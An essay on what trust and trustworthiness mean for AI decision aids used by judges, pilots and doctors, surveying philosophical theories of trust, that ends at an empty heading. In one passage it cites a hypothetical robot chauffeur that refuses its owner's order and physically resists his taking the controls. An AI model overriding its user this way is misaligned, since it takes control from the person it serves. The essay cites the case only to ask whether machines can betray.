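# Trustworthy AI for judges, pilots and doctors: what trustworthiness means and how it can be secured

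## How AI advises judges, pilots and doctors

A decision support system is a computer system that gives advice, a score or a warning to a person, who then makes the decision. People whose mistakes can end a life or take away someone's freedom now use such systems. A judge may see a score for how likely a defendant is to miss the next hearing. An airline crew hears a recorded voice telling them to climb because another aircraft is getting too close, and a hospital doctor gets an alert that a patient may be developing a dangerous infection. Whether these people should follow the advice depends on how good it is and on what they can find out about it in the time they have.

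Decision support leaves the decision to a person, unlike automatic systems such as bank software that blocks a card payment before anyone at the bank has looked at it. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) uses the term "AI-assisted decision-making" only for arrangements in which humans make the decisions and are responsible for them. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because someone who approves every recommendation unread decides in name only, and some airliners can carry out the advice themselves while the pilots watch.

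Zhang counts an application as high-stakes where a bad decision can have highly negative consequences. Part of this is that the harm cannot be undone. A court cannot give back a month in jail, whereas a lender can write off a bad loan. Time pressure matters too, since a crew has seconds and a doctor on a ward perhaps an hour, while a judge rarely has to decide that fast but may have a long list of cases. The person who bears the risk is often not the one who uses the system. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, call such people "decision subjects", as a patient is when a doctor uses the system. Pilots are unusual because they share the danger with their passengers. Decision subjects also differ in how much choice they have. A patient who distrusts a clinic's software can look for another clinic, but a defendant cannot pick another judge, and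 passengers have no say in what equipment the cockpit carries.

### A score for the judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge must decide whether the accused goes home until trial and on what conditions. Because the accused is presumed innocent, the judge weighs what might happen before the trial, chiefly a missed court date or a new offence. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, estimates the likelihood of such events from nine facts about the person's age, present charge and record. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt the tool, explains the method. Each fact earns a fixed number of points, and the totals are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest. A separate flag marks a raised likelihood of arrest for a violent offence.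 Only four facts affect the failure-to-appear score: a pending charge, an earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an older missed hearing. Age counts towards the new-arrest score but not the failure-to-appear score. Neither score uses race or gender, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes.

The second score estimates arrests rather than crimes. A person who offends but isn't arrested counts as a success in the data, and an innocent person who is arrested counts as a failure.

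Each locality turns the scores into a recommendation using its own table, which matches scores to conditions of release. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes a table that runs from green, the least restrictive, to red. Local officials fill in the table according to their policies, their state's law and the supervision they can afford, so a defendant with the same scores could get different recommendations in two counties. The judge may accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

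The amount of information judges have besides the score varies a good deal. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) draws on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses at a hearing between cash bail and release on the defendant's signature. In the four Utah counties of *Triage Score* (2026), there was no live hearing at this stage, and the judge worked from a paper file. It held the charges, the police officer's sworn statement, any criminal history the judge chose to look up online and, in a randomly chosen part of the cases, the PSA. The score probably has more influence when the judge has so little other information.

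### A warning for the crew

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called ACAS, of which the most common version is TCAS II. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. It uses radio replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out their distance, bearing and height. According to a booklet on TCAS II from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the system mainly relies on the time left before the aircraft meet. It calculates this by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two jets 7.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 30 seconds left, while a light aircraft closing at 300 knots has 30 seconds left at 2.5 nautical miles. A warning set at a fixed distance would therefore come too late for the jets or too early for the light aircraft.

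The system can then issue two kinds of advisory. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or fly at some other vertical rate, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should begin to respond to a resolution advisory within five seconds.

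The pilots still fly the aircraft but have little discretion. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow the advisory at once, even if air traffic control instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it, which moves the system from decision support towards automation. EUROCONTROL reports that 31% of A320-family aircraft were operating with this function in September 2021.

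The system also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS II, but it did not prevent the collision because the jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing.

### An alert for the doctor

AI commonly advises doctors in two ways. A hospital warning system for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection, calculates a risk score from the temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results in the patient's electronic record. It updates the score as new readings arrive and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the maker or the hospital. An image-reading system takes a scan, such as a mammogram or a chest X-ray, and returns a score, a mark on the suspicious area, or both. In both cases the doctor decides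 what to do next, such as starting antibiotics, ordering a biopsy or sending the patient home.

The sepsis system raises no alert for most patients, and the image reader marks nothing on most scans. A busy doctor can easily take this as reassurance. The doctor also usually has information the system lacks, such as the patient's own account or how the patient looks. In this respect the doctor is more like the Wisconsin judge than the pilot, who has no time to gather more information.

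### Rules, trained models and language models

People call all of these systems AI, though they work in different ways. TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions, follows rules that engineers wrote down, so anyone with the specification can trace why it gave a particular advisory. Vereschak and colleagues use a European Commission definition of AI that covers any system that takes in data, interprets it and decides on the best action towards a goal. TCAS II fits that definition reasonably well, though some readers would not call it AI. The stronger reason to include it is that pilots have used automatic advice for decades, which makes aviation the best-documented of the three cases.

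A narrow machine-learning model does one task, using a rule it learns from examples rather than one written by a person. Developers give it thousands of past cases with the right answers, such as scans labelled with whether the patient turned out to have cancer, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The trained model may be very accurate without providing reasons that a doctor could check. But because its task is fixed, testers can run it on new scans and count its errors.

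The PSA sits between the two. Researchers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to find out which facts predicted missed hearings and new arrests, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. They used the findings to set the weights in a fixed, public table of points, so a defence lawyer can work out the score by hand.

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is first trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. It can respond to almost any question in fluent prose, whether the subject is bail law or drug doses. This breadth makes it useful, but also makes its reliability hard to establish, because there is no single task on which to count its errors. It can cite a court case that does not exist in the same confident style as a real one.

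### Present use in courts, cockpits and clinics

Risk scores are routine in American courts. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, and APPR refers to hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. *Where are PRAI being used*, an undated survey, counts 11 states and another 178 counties that use one of the common national tools.

Judges have started using language models more recently, and for other work. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% reported, and judges preferred products built for lawyers to general chatbots. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more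 likely to reply, or less likely if they preferred not to admit to them. Even if the 112 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. I read the figures as showing that most judges have tried AI but far fewer use it regularly. Some judges have gone further. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a Florida magistrate judge, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

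In cockpits, by contrast, practically every airline pilot works with automatic advice, because collision avoidance systems have been compulsory worldwide since the early 2000s, but systems that learn from data are still rare. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the public comments when AVweb, an aviation news site, reported on the proposal in 2026. The same report covered a cockpit decision aid that was a finalist in a competition. The aid helps a crew organise information and compare options, and its developer says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker."

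Doctors report the heaviest use of AI. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% used AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), followed by discharge instructions and notes (30%), while 17% used it for help with diagnosis (O'Reilly, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 2026). Most of the growth is therefore in reading and paperwork, although a summary of the standard of care is also advice if the doctor treats the patient by it. The survey probably misses some use, since a doctor may not think of an alert built into the hospital's record system as AI.

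### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Relying on a system means acting on the assumption that it will do what one expects. On most philosophical accounts, trust requires more than this. Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and Zhang defines both by the outcome. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation. A radiologist over-relies on software if she would have called a scan clear but orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow.

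Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. The standard example is the collision near Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. Two aircraft were converging at the same height, and the collision avoidance system issued advisories for one crew to climb and the other to descend. But a controller had told the first crew to descend, and they did. With both aircraft descending, they collided, and 71 people died. EUROCONTROL was already preparing a safety bulletin on this danger. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes five incidents in which a poor response to an advisory had made things worse, and the first involved a controller's instruction opposite to the advisory.

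These definitions are useful for counting errors afterwards, but less useful to a person making a decision, who does not yet know whether the advice is right. Zhang concedes that following a highly reliable system can be a sensible strategy even in a case where the system turns out to be wrong. With a risk score, it is not always clear what "wrong" would mean. If a defendant with the lowest score misses a hearing, that does not prove the score wrong, because a low score means only that a missed hearing is unlikely. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back.

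Aviation leaves pilots little choice about whether to act on an advisory. Crews often regard an advisory as unnecessary, and in Europe more than two-thirds come before the aircraft have breached the controllers' minimum separation. But EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can judge in real time whether an advisory was needed, so the crew must follow it. American courts give judges more discretion. The judge must decide on the law and all the evidence, and the score is one item among the rest. Doctors mostly have to decide case by case whether to act on the advice, with a patient waiting.

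## How reliance differs from trust

A pilot who climbs on a collision advisory that she thinks unnecessary is still relying on the system, because she flies as though it is right. She doesn't have to like it or feel sure of it. Philosophers use "reliance" in this sense, to mean acting on a supposition about what will happen. Sanford Goldberg's 2020 definition covers people, artefacts and natural processes. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) quotes it and gives an example of each: a ticket seller, a microwave door, and a tide that a sailor expects to peak at half past eight.

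Richard Holton pointed out in 1994 that to rely on something happening, people need only plan as if it will happen, and they may doubt that it will. A surgeon who books the operating theatre for nine relies on the porters even if she half expects them to be late. Reliance also responds to practical reasons. A crew has good reason to act on an advisory to climb, because a needless climb does little harm and a collision could kill everyone, but that reason doesn't make the crew trust the equipment. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats this difference as a puzzle, because if practical reasons can lead us to rely but not to trust, it is hard to see how trust could involve reliance. Most philosophers still think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's much-quoted phrase, but they disagree about what the factor is.

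### Betrayal and disappointment

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) shaped the modern debate with an example about a local shop. Someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves, and the customers have nowhere else to buy. They keep shopping there, counting on new security guards to scare off the poisoner and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. The customers still rely on other people but no longer trust them, because they now count on fear and self-interest instead of good will.

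Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people react when the other person fails them. Someone who trusted can feel betrayed, or at least let down, whereas someone who merely relied is only disappointed. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have run late, but they would have had no complaint against him, because he had never agreed to tell them the time.

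Baier's example of Kant separates two ways of depending on people. Later writers use the same test to separate people from things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock that breaks, leaving its owner disappointed but not betrayed. Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, contrasts trusting a friend to turn up for coffee with counting on the coffee to keep her awake. If the friend stays away, Hawley may feel owed an apology. It would be confused to resent the coffee, though she might fairly resent a barista who served her decaf by mistake. Hawley agrees with Baier that we can merely rely on people too. Noisy teenagers in a café may keep her awake as well as the coffee does, but they owe her nothing if they fall silent.

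The betrayal test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while believing that he may well misuse it, in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. If he damages it, they can hardly claim betrayal, yet many people would say they trusted him. Holton holds that we trust someone when we rely on them, treat them as a person responsible for what they do (the "participant stance"), and are ready to feel betrayed if they fail us. Karen Jones objected that a friend might fail us purely by accident, when betrayal would be the wrong thing to feel. A readiness to feel betrayed therefore doesn't explain when the feeling would be justified, and the main theories of trust try to explain this.

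### Goodwill and the confidence trickster

According to Baier, a person who trusts counts on another's good will, and betrayal is the discovery that it was missing. She defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will". A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, but only the trust can be betrayed.

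Baier also thinks that we trust someone *with* something, such as a child, a secret or our health, and that the trusted person has some discretion, within limits, in looking after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kindly he meant it. By Baier's own example, a person needs more than goodwill to deserve trust, because he must also understand what others have and have not entrusted to him.

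In 1996 Jones developed the idea further, defining trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the thought of someone counting on her will move her to act. The expectation helps explain why people sometimes resent trust they didn't ask for, since they seldom object to being thought kind. Jones also noticed that the optimism in trust affects how we read evidence. If a friend we trust is late, we look for an innocent explanation before we consider that she doesn't care. This habit makes friendship easier, but it can also make a trusting person miss signs that would be plain to anyone else.

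Holton's confidence trickster is the best-known objection to the view that trust is reliance on goodwill. A swindler picks a victim because she is kind and tells her a sad story so that she will give him money out of sympathy. He relies on her goodwill and accepts the risk that it might run out, but he doesn't trust her, and he would have no right to feel betrayed if she refused. Trust must therefore involve something more than relying on someone's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Zac Cogley's reply that trust includes the belief that the other person *owes* us goodwill, and a trickster doesn't believe his victim owes him any. The reply works, but it makes the theory depend more on what people owe one another and less on how they feel.

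People can also trust without expecting goodwill. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for her professionalism. A defender of Baier can answer that even this patient counts on a minimum of goodwill, since he assumes the doctor does not wish him harm. The defender can also widen "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, as Jones did in 1996. Jones later gave that up, because a word that covers every decent motive no longer picks out any in particular. For the professions, O'Neill's example is the more serious of the two objections. Passengers trust their lives to pilots they never meet, and it seems strained to say they count on the pilot's kindness towards them.

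### An interest in keeping the relationship

On Russell Hardin's account, published in 2002, a person is trustworthy towards me when she wants our relationship to continue and for that reason treats my interests as part of her own. He calls this "encapsulated interest", and it does not require kindness. It explains a good deal of ordinary commerce. I may know nothing about my mechanic's character except that he would like me to come back next year, and that gives him a reason to fix my brakes properly. The theory works best between people who can predict little about each other beyond where their self-interest lies.

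The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants them to stay so that he can daydream about having sex with them. They don't know this. He meets Hardin's conditions, since he has a real interest in the relationship and looks after most of their interests as a result. Yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they learned why he was treating them well, so in this case Hardin has described only a reliable employer.

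Hardin's account also has trouble with people who deal with each other only once. A defendant may see a bail judge for a few minutes and never again, so the judge has little to gain from keeping up the relationship. Hardin could point to the judge's interest in their own reputation or the court's, but that interest depends on relationships with other people.

Some theorists see no gap between trust and reliance. They hold what Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. These views are simple, but they can't explain what Baier's shoppers lost if the guards made the food as safe as it had been before.

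### Commitment

In 2014, Hawley instead defined trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a reply to Hawley, quotes this definition and her unusually broad list of what counts as a commitment. For Hawley, a commitment may be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and may come with a role whether or not the person welcomes it, and the person's motive for keeping it doesn't matter.

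The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who counts on the leftovers relies on her without trusting her. If she agrees to bring lunch for both of them, the colleague can trust her, and she breaks her word if she doesn't bring it. The commitment can also be to someone other than the person who trusts. Suppose your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on that lift. Hawley says you trust the friend, although the friend promised you nothing.

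Hawley's account also explains distrust, which goodwill theories struggle to do. I can distrust a man because he is careless, without thinking that he wishes me ill. On this view, I distrust him because I think he has made a commitment and won't keep it. Where nobody has made a commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley imagines two armed strangers meeting in a lawless desert in the Wild West. One may be fairly confident that the other won't shoot, but this isn't trust, and a stranger who does shoot has many vices but isn't untrustworthy. Predicting what people will do instead of trusting them can insult them. If a friend promises to meet me and I merely estimate the odds that she will come, I fail to take her promise seriously as a promise.

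This account seems the most promising for people in professional roles. A pilot makes a commitment to her passengers by taking the job, so they can trust her without knowing her or assuming she cares about them in particular. The account also explains O'Neill's example of the doctor.

Hawley's definition also has counterexamples. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a shopper called Hillary knows that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas and has always kept that promise. She buys the present from a local shop instead, because she likes to support local business. Hawley's definition makes her distrustful, because she believes the retailer has a commitment but doesn't rely on it, yet she plainly doesn't distrust the retailer. The suggested repair is to count people as distrustful only if they hold back *because* they doubt that the other will deliver. A matching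 change lets Hillary trust the retailer without buying from it, provided she believes she could rely on it if she did.

Andrew Kirton's example is harder for Hawley's theory to handle. An enlisted man whose ship had sunk was struggling in the water while the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They followed it and nearly let him drown, and he felt betrayed. He had trusted them to break a commitment. Hawley could reply that the rescuers also had a weightier, unspoken commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if we may find an unspoken commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, we can no longer use the theory to judge when the feeling is justified. Jones gave up the broad reading of goodwill for much the same reason.

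Margaret Urban Walker's theory is close to Hawley's. She separates expecting *that* someone will act in a certain way from expecting it *of* them, and ties trust to the second. Like Hawley, she accepts a range of motives, so a trustworthy person may act from pride in her role or from fear of the penalties for doing badly. All these theorists were writing about trust in people, and philosophers dispute how far any of their accounts applies to machines.

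### Trusting a rope, and trusting without checking

Nguyen thinks the debate has wrongly assumed that only people, or groups of people, can be trusted. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors talk of no longer trusting the ground. He proposes that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, in which we rely on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, since she has to put her weight somewhere, but she doesn't trust it, so she examines each step. On an ordinary pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about other things as she walks. Trust in this sense is a settled disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional moment of doubt.

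Nguyen accepts Baier's test and argues that objects can pass it. When firm ground gives way, the walker feels something sharper than disappointment, which Nguyen compares to feeling betrayed by a failing memory or shaking hands. He argues that unquestioning trust lets an outside thing become part of how we think and act, so when it fails, part of our own functioning fails. He does not hold that a rope can deserve moral blame, and he presents this attitude as one form of trust alongside the trust we have in people.

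Goldberg would say that the resentment is really aimed at whoever made the thing. That may be right about a new telephone that stops working, but it doesn't explain feeling betrayed by the ground, which nobody made. Nor does it fit a climber deciding whether to use an old rope, who needs to know what has happened to that particular rope since it left the factory, however good the manufacturer's intentions were. A follower of Baier could still reply that a person who falls feels only shock, and that "betrayed by the ground" is a figure of speech. The two sides disagree about whether betrayal requires someone who has done wrong. Hawley and Baier think it does, while Nguyen thinks wrongdoing is only one kind of betrayal. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further than Nguyen and treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and our own senses that comes before we can form any justified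 beliefs. On her view, it is a mistake to define trust as reliance plus something else.

The state Nguyen describes matters in cockpits and hospitals, whatever one makes of the rope example. A doctor who has stopped wondering whether an alert system or a colleague is reliable will not notice when either becomes unreliable. The unquestioning attitude saves effort, and nobody could get through a day without it, but it also stops people from making the checks that would reveal a fault.

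In Mariarosaria Taddeo's 2010 account, trust is a property of reliance rather than a separate relation. The less monitoring the relying person needs to do, the more they trust. Suppose two consultants each delegate a procedure to a junior doctor. One watches every stitch, and the other reads the notes afterwards. Both rely on the junior, but the second trusts her more. The idea has roots in older work. The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote that trust matters "before one can monitor" what others do, and Baier thought that trusting someone leaves them some discretion.

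Taddeo's view makes trust something one could measure, which is why Ferrario adopts it for AI. But it leaves out why the monitoring stopped. The second consultant may have stopped checking because he has worked with this junior for two years, or because he is tired and wants to go home. He saves the same effort either way, but only the first is a good reason. The view also cannot explain betrayal, since a patient might feel betrayed by the tired consultant for reasons that the amount of monitoring he saved does not capture.

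### Trust and trustworthiness

That difficulty comes from using one word for two different things. Trust is an attitude that someone has, while trustworthiness is a property of the person, or perhaps the thing, that the attitude is about. Either can exist without the other, as when investors trust a swindler or a patient refuses to listen to an excellent doctor because of her accent.

Trust can also be reasonable and still turn out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when, for instance, it rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* when its target is in fact trustworthy. A patient who trusts a surgeon after checking her qualifications and record has justified trust, even if she has begun to drink since the record was compiled. If a patient picks a fine surgeon because he likes her name, his trust is well-grounded but unjustified. His operation will probably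 go well, but the same method could just as easily have led him to a bad surgeon.

Theories of trustworthiness differ because philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier holds that a trustworthy person acts from goodwill, while Hawley holds that she avoids commitments she will not fulfil, which takes caution in making promises as well as diligence in keeping them. This caution matters in the professions, because Hawley expects a trustworthy informant to judge her own competence and speak only where she has it. A general practitioner who says "I don't know, see a specialist" therefore shows trustworthiness. But if avoiding broken commitments were enough, a person who never committed herself to anything would be trustworthy. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, find that implausible and tie trustworthiness to a disposition to fulfil one's obligations.

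Some philosophers regard trustworthiness as a virtue, a settled trait of character. Nancy Potter, for instance, describes a trustworthy person as someone others can count on, because of the sort of person she is, to take care of what they entrust to her. Jones objects that nobody can be required to show a vice, whereas we are sometimes required to be untrustworthy. If two people count on me to be in different places at the same hour, I must fail one of them. An emergency doctor with two patients and one operating theatre faces the same problem, and few people would think worse of her character for failing one of them.

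O'Neill has argued for years that public discussion focuses too much on trust and too little on trustworthiness. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy, which she calls trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". She does not think restoring lost trust in institutions is a sensible aim in itself, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. In an interview, Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she describes trust as the response and says that aligning it with trustworthiness is the difficult part.

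It follows from her argument that nobody can directly produce trust in themselves, because the other party decides whether to give it. An institution can be trustworthy and give people evidence to judge whether it is. Campaigns that raise trust without improving either the institution's conduct or the evidence help those who want to deceive, since only they benefit from misplaced trust.

### A tax adviser whose employer audits the work

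*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser you know to be slapdash. You also know that his boss regularly audits his work, so you can rely on him to do a good job with your tax return. Pritchard concludes that you have good reason to rely on the adviser although you don't trust him.

Baier would agree. You count on the effect of the audits, as her shoppers counted on the guards, not on the adviser's attitude to you. Hardin should agree too, provided the adviser is careful because of his job and not because he wants to keep you as a client. On Hawley's definition, however, this seems to be trust, because the adviser has committed to preparing your return, you rely on him to do it, and his motive doesn't matter. Walker allows fear of penalties as a motive, so she might also call it trust.

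The betrayal test doesn't settle the matter. If he botches the return, you have a real complaint that Kant's neighbours could not make, because he took your money and broke his word. But you can hardly say that he abused your confidence, because you never had any in him. Hawley seems right that his commitment gives you a claim on him, and Baier seems right that having this claim doesn't by itself amount to trusting him.

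In her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that audit can support and reveal trustworthiness if it is done well, but that much recent audit has produced mistrust instead. In the tax case, a good audit gives you reason to rely on the finished return, but no reason to trust the adviser with anything his boss won't see, such as a quick answer over the telephone.

You also still have to trust someone, because you now depend on the boss to check the adviser's work carefully and report what he finds. On Taddeo's view, too, the monitoring continues, but the boss does it instead of you. If he stops auditing, you lose your reason for relying on the adviser, and unless somebody tells you, you will sign the next return as you signed the last.

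## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy

If a hospital audits its sepsis warning system and the result is good, doctors have a reason to rely on the alerts. Whether they could also trust the system depends on what trust adds to reliance. Most theories of trust between people add goodwill, a commitment or a responsibility, and software seems to have none of these. Some philosophers therefore think the phrase "trustworthy AI", which governments and companies now use freely, makes no sense. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI. He called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", as Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) report in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*.

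### The sceptical argument

Zanotti and colleagues reject the sceptics' argument, but they set it out clearly:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations towards whoever trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. AI systems therefore cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. A surgeon who operates drunk is untrustworthy, but neither term would apply to a sepsis alert, just as neither "red" nor "blue" applies to the number seven.

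Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against each family of theories of trust. All of them hold that someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, and stands to lose if it fails. These conditions can hold for a doctor using a sepsis system. Some theorists require nothing more and treat trust as a rational prediction, but Ryan argues that this describes only reliance, because it leaves out why the other party acts. Theorists of goodwill require the trusted party to care that somebody is counting on them. A sepsis system issues an alert because a score has passed a threshold, and it does not care whether the patient lives. Other theorists require the trusted party to understand what people expect and to be open to blame for letting them down, and nobody could sensibly blame the software for a missed infection.

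Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. When his wife urgently needs to get to hospital, he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to say that the robot betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice. Ryan agrees, and concludes that only a full moral agent can betray anyone.

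Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes the same case for medicine. Hatherley describes a thief who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine on Monday because he has watched her do it every week, and a patient in pain who goes to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts. Hatherley argues that we rely on a diagnostic system as the thief relies on the homeowner, and compares trusting it to trusting the sun to rise. He also quotes Russell Hardin as saying that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests, although Hardin's theory of trust asks only that the other party take my interests as its own.

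An obvious objection is that these writers took their standard from human relationships and then found that machines fall short of it. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, the philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) tries to justify the standard by asking what trust is for. People are vulnerable because they depend on one another. Telling a trustworthy friend "I'm counting on you" gives them an extra reason to come through, so trusting people makes it safer to depend on them. In a shorter piece, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al points out that a car is no less likely to break down because its driver is counting on it, and that YouTube's recommendations don't improve when viewers trust them. Al's test doesn't limit trust to human beings, since a dog can respond to its owner's trust, and so can a hospital, through its staff.

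Al concludes that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect. Many patients would be satisfied with perfect care, but Al could fairly answer that they would be relying on the hospital rather than trusting it, and would have little protection if good care became inconvenient.

### An informant without beliefs

Pritchard, who told the story of the tax adviser, confines his argument to sources of information and requires much less than goodwill. He holds that a trustworthy informant must at least present what she believes to be true. A liar fails this condition even if she tells the truth by mistake. So does a schoolteacher who is secretly a creationist but teaches evolution very well, an example he takes from Jennifer Lackey. The teacher's lessons are accurate, so her pupils should rely on them. But Pritchard expects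 that a pupil who had turned away from a religious upbringing because of those lessons would feel betrayed on learning what the teacher believed.

According to Pritchard, a language model fails the condition because it has no beliefs, whereas the teacher hides hers. He thinks the model has learned to imitate human reasoning without understanding the sentences it produces, which makes it closer to a thermometer than to a liar. People who take it for a sincere informant are showing what computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding. Pritchard allows that people also trust objects, as a skydiver trusts a parachute, but he thinks chatbots don't merit this kind of trust either, because their answers could too easily be wrong.

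Both halves of the argument are open to doubt. Some people would say that the creationist teacher behaved well by keeping her private views out of the classroom, and a doctor who follows her hospital's sepsis guideline while privately doubting it is in a similar position. Pritchard admits that not everyone agrees that the model lacks understanding. Part of his evidence is that a model may describe one picture correctly but fail on another that looks identical to people. This shows that the model processes pictures differently from people, but it could still have beliefs about them.

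The argument matters when a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug dose and gets a fluent paragraph that reads like a colleague's opinion. It hardly affects a sepsis score, because doctors don't take the number as a sincere statement.

### What sceptics fear from the word

Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages them to see machines as human, and shifts responsibility away from the companies that make and use the systems. Andreas Matthias made a respectable argument for shifting responsibility, holding that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly blamed for what it does. Ryan answers that a company must make sure its product does no harm, however independently the product behaves. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, he finds it absurd for the manufacturer to blame the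 car's autonomy.

People probably don't need official encouragement to humanise machines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that people apply social rules to computers and read personalities into them. In one study it cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding is about how people talk, and a sceptic can accept it and still think they are confused. But it suggests that renaming trustworthy AI "reliable AI", as Ryan proposes, would do little to change how a patient feels about a chatbot.

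Hatherley expects the relationship between doctor and patient to become shallower if doctors have to defer to AI systems. When a doctor uses a stethoscope, the patient trusts her judgement of what she hears. But if an AI system diagnosed better than she could, Hatherley argues, she would have a duty to defer to it, and the patient would then depend on the judgement of something he cannot trust. Aviation gives some reason to doubt that deferring weakens trust. Pilots must obey a collision advisory at once, and passengers do not seem to trust them less for it. Even if a doctor defers to a machine, her patient can still trust her to choose a good one, to notice when it does not fit his case, and to tell him the truth about the result. Hatherley's concern is stronger if doctors stop doing those things.

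### Obligations without goodwill

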